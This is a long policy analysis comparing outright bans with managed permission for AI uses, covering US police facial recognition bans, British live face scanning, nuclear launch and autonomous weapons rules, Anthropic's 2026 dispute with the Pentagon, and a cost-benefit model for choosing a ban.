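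American police almost always use facial recognition on photos rather than live video. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) recounts that the police in Tampa tried live recognition in 2001, and the logs showed that it had not identified anyone in their database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems but never switched them on, because they expected too much opposition. Live recognition was therefore rare in American cities even where no law forbade it.

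### What San Francisco banned

In May 2019, Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that San Francisco had become the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The police were not using it at the time, according to MIT Technology Review, so the ban changed little for them.

San Francisco's ordinance said departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) explains. This broad wording kept officers from borrowing the software or asking a friend elsewhere for the results, which a ban only on buying or using it would have allowed. The ordinance did not cover private companies.

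Seven months later the city loosened the ban, because it had also outlawed ordinary phones and computers with built-in face recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets departments own such devices if they need them for another purpose, cannot delete the function and don't use it. Departments may also keep face recognition results they receive by accident, as long as they did not request the results and they log them.

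The amendment made the rest of the ban harder to interpret. The ban now covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and information obtained from it. Read literally, this wording excludes searches that another town's police run on their own computers. But that reading would leave the rule on accidental results with little purpose, so the supervisors probably still meant to forbid requests to outsiders. The amendment also gives the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue, which makes it hard to sue over a single search that an officer has already finished.

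Boston followed with a ban in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Maine's 2021 law forbade most government use but let police ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for a search in serious cases. This gave officers a lawful way to make the kind of request that police elsewhere were making informally.

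### Searches by other police forces

Some of the bans allowed these requests. A police spokesman in Easthampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup (2021) that police there could use a match as evidence if it came from another police agency but not from a business. Northampton's police chief thought results from either were acceptable. An aide to the councillor who wrote Boston's ban confirmed that the city's police might have access through other agencies.

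In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photos through facial recognition for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five requests since 2019, some to the police in Daly City and some to a regional intelligence centre, and none produced a match. Austin's police had made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, complained that police were "using it but not saying they are using it".

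Five searches is very few compared with New York, where police ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* by Ban the Scan, which campaigns for a ban there. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so at the same rate San Francisco's police would have run about 2,000 over a similar period. Even if they hid nine requests for every one they recorded, the ban would have kept them far below that. However, a hidden search is worse than a recorded one for the person it identifies, because a defence lawyer cannot challenge a match that police have not disclosed.

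### Reversals in Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia barred local police from buying or using facial recognition from July 2021 unless the legislature authorised it. The legislature did so in 2022, and the new law took effect that July. It listed the purposes for which police could search, forbade them to track people in public in real time, and did not let them use a match to justify a warrant. The software had to score at least 98 percent for true positives in a federal test. That score measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database, not how often it picks out someone innocent, so protecting bystanders depended more on a separate requirement that the software perform similarly across races and sexes.

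New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In 2022, as murders rose, the city council replaced the ban at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell. The new ordinance let police use the technology after a crime, with a supervisor's approval, but not as a "surveillance tool". Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police had been using it for years before 2022, although it wasn't allowed.

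By then Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was building a much more powerful system. Its network has about 5,000 cameras. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reported that more than 200 of them could recognise faces and that they sent alerts to officers' phones for at least two years. The watchlist had about 250 names, and the group chose some of them, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, and nobody told the people arrested that facial recognition had been used.

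The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post revealed them. She then asked the council to make them legal. She argued that everyone had seen their benefit, citing the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January and the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail in May, when the cameras helped track one of them (Biometric Update). The proposal's sponsor on the council withdrew it in August.

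Emails that the researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained under public records law suggest that the use continued anyway. According to Stanley, officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 to find suspects. When Wollenweber complained, the department answered that these requests did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. That answer would have been harder to defend under San Francisco's original wording, which covered information obtained from the technology. The ACLU believes the practice was still going on in April 2026. It has no records from after November 2025, but the inference is reasonable because the department never ordered officers to stop.

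New Orleans weakens the argument that bans fail and rules permitting some use work. Its police broke the 2020 ban, then the looser 2022 rule, and then apparently their own chief's suspension order.

### Federal agents in cities with bans

A city's ban applies only to the city's own staff. In early 2026 federal immigration agents scanned protesters' faces in Minneapolis with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and the Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* describes the photographs. *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens* (Burke and Tau, 2026) reports that agents stopped Luis Martinez in a Minneapolis suburb while he was on his way to work. The app found no match for his face, and the agents let him go only when he showed them his American passport.

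Illinois and Chicago have sued the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that its agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. They also allege that people cannot refuse a scan and that the department keeps the images for 15 years, even without an arrest (Biometric Update). The department says the app uses a high matching threshold.

Cities have little power over federal agents' use of facial recognition. In July 2026 a federal judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to unmask and show their badges, finding that it probably interfered unconstitutionally with the federal government's work, according to Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*. A city law against federal face scans would probably fail for the same reason.

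Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document described in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). The app would search hundreds of millions of images. With the error rate in the earlier example, a search of 200 million faces would return about 20 innocent people, so the match threshold would have to be much stricter. Some local police already had access to an ICE app by June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). A city can forbid its own officers to use such an app, but it can't forbid the county sheriff's deputies to use it.

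### Wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler named 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Two more cases have come to light since. A North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*). Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque.

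Two years earlier, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) counted only seven cases known to the ACLU. But nine of the 14 arrests had already happened by then, so part of the increase comes from old cases surfacing. There must be others that nobody has noticed. There is no national count of searches, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

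Police policies usually treat a match as a lead that officers have to confirm. But the usual ways of confirming it are not independent of the software, which picks out people who look like the suspect. If police put one of them in a photo line-up beside people who look less like the suspect, the witness will tend to choose the lookalike. At least seven of the wrongful arrests involved line-ups like this. In other cases an officer compared the two photos and accepted the match.

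Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and sent back her name. The Maryland detectives never ran a search themselves, so a ban on police searches would not have helped her, though a ban on acting on the results might have if the detectives had known or asked where the name came from.

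Courts and legislatures have begun to restrict what police may do with a match. To settle a lawsuit, Detroit agreed that officers would not request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case refused to dismiss it, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). These rules restrict arrests based on a match but leave the search itself legal. Three of the 14 wrongful arrests happened in Detroit, all before the settlement, although three is too few to prove much about its effect.

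### Accuracy and crime

The largest test of bias, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019, covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. When deciding whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In database searches, Black women had the most false matches, though a few algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. The best algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But the institute tested mainly on mugshots, visa photos and other official pictures, while police often start with a blurred still. Most of the known wrongful arrests have been of Black people.

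There is some evidence that photo searches help against violent crime. In 2024 the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues published a study of 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, comparing changes in crime between cities whose police adopted facial recognition and cities whose police had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the racial gap in arrests for violent crime did not widen. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, covering more than a thousand cities, found that adoption widened the racial gap in arrests.

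Cities do not adopt facial recognition at random, and a police force that buys it may also be hiring analysts and putting up cameras. The study can only partly separate these effects. Supporters of bans should take its finding seriously, because if the effect is real, a ban leads to deaths that the technology would have prevented. The cities with bans provide no direct test of this. In San Francisco, for example, the police were not running any searches for the ban to stop.

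### Britain

Britain allows police to use live facial recognition and is only now writing a law for it. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on privacy or done enough to check the software for bias. The judges did not find the cameras' use disproportionate, so police could carry on once they wrote better policies. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022.

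Police use of live facial recognition has grown quickly. London's Metropolitan Police used cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

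The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites police figures showing that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year. It gives no figure for a comparable area without cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused. The Met counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. These numbers are small, but no one can produce comparable figures for American cities with bans.

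On 4 November 2026 the British government promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only where they have reason to think wanted people may be present. A new watchdog would monitor forces and could ask a court to stop one that broke the rules. Police would have to follow a statutory code, and independent testers would check the software for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the proposals, which followed a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

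On 17 November, before the Police Reform Bill that is to contain the law had reached Parliament, William Webster, who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan. But he had seen forces using live recognition in different ways, and wanted to know how the law would define a necessary use (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament passes a law. The government has instead paid to triple the number of camera vans, so any limits in the law will have to apply to a practice police already rely on.

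### What a local ban achieves

A local ban seems to greatly reduce facial recognition searches by the city's own police, even when some officers evade it. Bans work best where the police have never depended on the technology. San Francisco's ban was still in the city's code in 2024, even after the city exempted police cameras and drones from its other surveillance rules (San Francisco Administrative Code). In New Orleans, where the police were already using the technology and murders were rising, the ban lasted less than two years.

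A city's ban does little to protect its residents from searches by other police. A San Franciscan's driving licence photo is as likely as anyone else's to resemble a suspect in Florida, and a federal agent can scan residents' faces on Market Street. The ban mainly protects people whom the city's own police might wrongly suspect, including some who live elsewhere.

Cities could also do more about searches that other forces run for their officers. San Francisco requires departments to log results they receive without asking, but an officer who requests a search from another force is breaking the law and has a strong reason not to record it. Maine allows a few requests through a named office, which weakens the ban but leaves a record that a judge or defence lawyer can ask to see.

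## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. Limits on military AI come instead from governments' own policies, treaties and, in one recent American case, a supplier's contract. Several governments have come close to banning machines from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. There is no such ban on weapons that choose their own targets, which the United States allows and develops while managing their risks.

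### Commitments on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording is narrower than the American policy because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

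A later government can drop any of these promises without asking anyone. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Congress instead included in the defence act for 2025 a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear orders. The statement has no penalty and does not mention warning systems.

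Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only a "major military operation", which could not start "without a human being involved". Under the second version, an army could let software pick every target as long as a general had ordered the attack.

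Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account said only that the two countries should keep AI in general "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The 2024 statement, by contrast, contained a sentence that each government could quote to the other.

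Leaders give up little by promising not to automate a nuclear launch, since few want a machine to be able to start a war without them. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened, though by most accounts it still relied on a few officers in a bunker.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

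On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov was in the loop, and it helped that he had a second source and a reason to doubt the first. If one AI system combined the satellite and radar data and reported a single figure, a person would still decide but would have nothing independent to check the figure against. Police have the same problem when they use a photo line-up to confirm a facial recognition match.

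Even a very accurate warning can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. In an invented example, an attack takes place on one day in a million, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a billion days, it would raise 990 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 10,000) ≈ 9%.

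A president who hears that the system catches 99 percent of attacks may not realise this, and might have less than ten minutes to think.

AI could also prepare the president's options. If the software lists three ways to retaliate but omits waiting for more evidence, it has narrowed the choice before the president makes it. The American promise covers "informing" the decision, so it requires a person somewhere in this process, but it doesn't specify how much time that person must have, whether they must see the raw data, or whether they must be able to get a second opinion. Without those details, a ban on automated launch would do little more than require a human signature.

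### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it sets a standard for their design, which must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack.

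| Weapon | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| A drone that circles an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Senior review before development and again before use in the field |

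Three senior officials carry out each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the one before development, and the acquisition chief for the one before fielding. They check that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. American bank supervisors allow a similar exception for untested models.

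This is managed permission, but the regulator and the user are in the same department. The reviewers know the weapons well and can demand any test result, which bank supervisors often cannot do. But they also want the weapons, and outsiders see little of their work. Congress has tried to reduce the secrecy by requiring yearly reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, but the Pentagon can still rewrite the directive.

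### The talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could keep the rest, subject to limits on targets, area and duration, so the proposal mostly manages risks rather than banning weapons. The United States has argued in the talks that the existing laws of war are enough and that automation could reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate. That may be true for some weapons, but it does not address the objection to weapons whose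 users cannot tell what they will hit.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed, and during the meeting the ICRC urged governments to act at once in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

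The UN arms conference decides by consensus, which let a few governments block negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The government experts will keep drafting a text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report.

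### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Opponents of a treaty also argue that nobody could check whether governments were obeying it. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack and a drone that does not may be the same aircraft with different software. Inspectors could examine every drone in a warehouse, and the army could change the software the next day. It would have good reason to do so in a war, because a drone that needs its pilot's approval cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio link.

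The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial answer in 2013. Each army would keep a secret log of who authorised each attack and publish a short code computed from the log. Changing the log would change the code, so investigators later examining a particular attack could tell whether the army had altered the log.

This could work for an attack that somebody already suspects, but it would not reveal weapons that keep no log. Even where a log exists, it shows only that a person pressed a button, not that they thought about the decision. If one operator supervises 100 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. Regular reporting helped financial regulators with a similar problem under the Volcker Rule, but nobody can demand such reports from armies at war.

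Verification may matter less than opponents suggest, though. Governments have banned other weapons without inspections, with mixed results.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the members of the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used such weapons widely. The United States had been developing one and cancelled it that October, while a Chinese company had been offering another for sale. The protocol has no inspections. It excludes blindness that a laser causes incidentally, for example when a soldier uses it to find the range of a target, and it allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

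No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since the protocol banned them. It is hard to know how much the protocol contributed to this, because armies had cheaper ways to put soldiers out of action and gave up little by accepting the ban.

Many armies already stocked anti-personnel mines when governments banned them in 1997. Campaigners had failed to get a total ban through talks that required consensus, so willing governments negotiated a treaty separately. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and they destroyed over 55 million mines.

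The treaty came under strain after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 and had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

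The mine ban is probably a better guide to a treaty on autonomous weapons than the laser ban, which the treaty's supporters often cite. Armies are already using drones with some autonomy, and a small country facing a large invader has the most to gain from weapons that need few soldiers. A mine is also a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without a human decision. The 98 governments could leave the consensus talks, as the opponents of mines did, and write a treaty without the United States and Russia. Such a treaty might reduce the number of countries that make autonomous weapons, but its members would be under the same pressure to leave if a neighbour that had not signed attacked them.

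### A ban written by a supplier

Even without a treaty, a company that sells AI to armies can prohibit some uses. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried this with terms that allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of what followed.

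In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and that it was essential to them.

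Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February in a public statement that also stressed how widely the Pentagon already used Claude (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

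Anthropic gave different reasons for restricting the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which supports a ban that could end when the technology improves. On surveillance, it argued that AI made possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better software would make that problem worse. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

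The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide how to fight. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. In court, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier with such control leaves the armed forces uncertain what they can rely on.

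Limiting AI to "lawful" uses restricts weapons less than surveillance. The Pentagon cannot change the Constitution or the Acts of Congress that restrict how the government may watch Americans, but its main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can change.

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once it was running on military systems. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael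 had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions were no defence. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

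Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

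Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make its two restrictions binding on the Pentagon. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. The restrictions were also hard to enforce while they lasted, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do. A supplier can keep its product out of a use it objects to if the customer honors the restriction or the supplier stops selling. Only Congress could apply both restrictions to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon and to the software the Pentagon writes itself.

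## Criteria for banning an AI use, tested against the cases

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons depended on how reliable its software was, but its objection to mass surveillance did not. Most arguments about banning AI uses, like the one about weapons, concern how well people can manage a risk.

### Comparing a ban with managed permission

Let B be the yearly benefit of some use of AI, and H the harm it would do each year if nobody controlled it. Under managed permission, people keep the benefit, but a share q of the harm gets past the safeguards, and running the system costs k. The net result is

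B − qH − k.

Under a ban, a share s of the use survives because people carry on in secret, relabel it or move it elsewhere. The surviving use brings the same share of the benefit and of the harm. The ban also stops some legitimate uses, which loses a benefit D, and it costs j to run. The net result is

sB − sH − D − j.

The ban does better when its result is higher, which rearranges to

(1 − s)B + D < (q − s)H + k − j.

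The left side is the benefit the ban destroys. The right side is the extra harm the ban prevents, plus any running costs it saves.

In an invented example, B is $10 million, H is $100 million, D is $5 million, and both systems cost $2 million to run. Safeguards let 30 percent of the harm through, so q is 0.3.

| Policy | Calculation ($ million) | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 − 100 | −90 |
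| Managed permission | 10 − 30 − 2 | −22 |
| Ban that 10 percent of use survives | 1 − 10 − 5 − 2 | −16 |
| Ban that 25 percent of use survives | 2.5 − 25 − 5 − 2 | −29.5 |

The ban is better than managed permission if 10 percent of the use survives and worse if 25 percent does. The two policies are equal when about 17 percent survives. At 25 percent, the ban still prevents more harm than managed permission, $75 million against $70 million, but it gives up $12.5 million of benefit to prevent that extra $5 million of harm.

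A ban is therefore rarely worthwhile unless the share of harm that management fails to prevent (q) is larger than the share of use that continues despite the ban (s). If s is as large as q, the ban prevents no extra harm, and only lower running costs could justify it, as can happen when the harm is small and supervision is expensive.

A larger H doesn't automatically favour a ban. If H were $10 billion in the example, the ban would be clearly better if 25 percent of the use continued despite it, but about $500 million worse than managing the risks if 35 percent did. The choice would depend almost entirely on which control prevented more harm, because the benefits and running costs would be small by comparison.

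The formula assumes that hidden use does as much harm as open use. It may do more, because nobody supervises it and its victims can't easily complain, as with the undisclosed face searches in cities with bans (see "American bans on police facial recognition"). If hidden use is m times as harmful, the right side of the formula becomes (q − ms)H + k − j. In the example, if 10 percent of use survives the ban, the ban is no longer worthwhile once hidden use is 1.6 times as harmful as open use. A ban can also drive out the most harmful users first, such as a large platform with millions of customers, which makes the remaining use less harmful on average.

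A ban should be compared with the management a government can really provide. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the nineteen states they studied besides the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Where nobody manages a risk, q is close to 1, and even a ban that is sometimes evaded could do better. But a government that can't make a foreign company test its model may also be unable to make that company obey a ban.

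### Five criteria

Nobody knows q or s in advance, but five features of a use give a rough idea of them and of the other terms.

**Is the harm grave or irreversible?** If a government permits a use and the safeguards turn out to be weak, it can tighten them, provided the harm so far is bearable. It can also repeal a mistaken ban, but it can't undo a death. The treaty banning landmines meets this criterion (see "Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons"). The American ban on onion futures does not, because limits on speculators' holdings could probably have protected the growers (see "Two American bans in derivatives, on onion futures and on event contracts").

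**Is there little legitimate benefit, or a good substitute?** The protocol against blinding lasers, under which armies gave up little, has held, while New Orleans soon dropped its ban on facial recognition, which its police were already using. B should count only what people lose after switching to the best substitute. If a substitute cuts B in the invented example from $10 million to $2 million, and D from $5 million to $1 million, the ban is still the better choice even if 25 percent of the use continues.

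**Can outsiders observe the boundary?** Anyone can see whether an exchange lists onion futures, but few people can see an officer email a photo to a neighbouring force. The boundary must also separate harmful conduct from harmless conduct, and a visible boundary may not. For example, event contracts on football and ordinary sports bets come from different kinds of company but look much the same to the customer.

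**Does the regulated party control the measures of risk?** If it does, safeguards probably prevent less harm than they appear to. German banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold (see "Bank capital rules that rely on the banks' own risk models"). Under the Volcker Rule, by contrast, supervisors could check a bank's account of its trades against its profits (see "The Volcker Rule against banks trading for their own profit").

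The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. A company that supplies AI for an area on the high-risk list can avoid the high-risk rules if it decides its own system poses no significant risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose their measurements to get a lower classification. They note that the EU has not published a method for calculating the risk.

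Independent testing is a milder remedy than a ban. In September 2026 California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a system of independent organisations that verify AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This is a small structural separation, because the company that builds the system no longer assesses it. The auditors could still have a reason to please the companies that pay them, as the credit rating agencies did. The fourth criterion therefore favours a ban most when outsiders can't measure the risk either.

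**Is displacement tolerable?** The Volcker Rule exists to protect insured deposits, so bets that move from banks to hedge funds should not count towards s. Undressing sites that move offshore still harm the same people, so they should count in full (see "The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices").

### Uses that are wrong at any level of risk

Some people think the law should ban certain uses of AI without weighing their risks against their benefits, on the grounds that some ways of treating a person are wrong however small the risk and however large the benefit to others. The European Commission gives a reason of this kind for the AI Act's bans.

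Gasiola and colleagues argue that the legislators behind the AI Act weighed a system's harm to people's rights against its purpose, then decided whether to avoid the risk with a ban, reduce it with conditions, or accept it. They disagree with scholars who think that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction. Their evidence includes the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work. Someone who believes rights are absolute could answer that the exceptions cover a different act, because checking whether a pilot is ill is not the same as checking whether a waiter is cheerful.

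The rights-based view still has to account for evasion. If the aim is to minimise violations, a ban that drives a practice underground could be worse than a licence, and the comparison of q with s applies again. If the aim is for the state never to authorise a wrong, the ban is justified even when people evade it. Most people think this way about torture. After the attacks of September 2001, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue warrants for torture, partly because he thought it would happen anyway and a warrant would restrain it. His critics replied that a court that approves torture takes part in it.

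The refusal to authorise is most persuasive when the government would be the user, as with social scoring or police surveillance. A state can usually control its own staff, so s may also be low. It is less persuasive for private conduct, where a ban on principle could leave more victims than inspection would.

### Five uses judged by the criteria

| Use | Grave or irreversible harm | Little benefit lost | Visible boundary | Regulated party measures the risk | Tolerable displacement | Better control |
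|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools made to undress people | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Ban |
| Automated nuclear launch | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Ban |
| Social scoring by public bodies | Often | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Ban |
| Emotion recognition at work | Sometimes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Ban |
| Credit scoring | Sometimes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Managed permission |

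The ban on undressing tools meets the criteria even though most of the largest sites stayed online. These tools have almost no legitimate benefit, so B and D are close to zero, and a ban is better if it allows even slightly less harmful use than management would. A site that ignores a ban would also ignore a licence condition. The same reasoning does not apply to a general image generator, which has many good uses.

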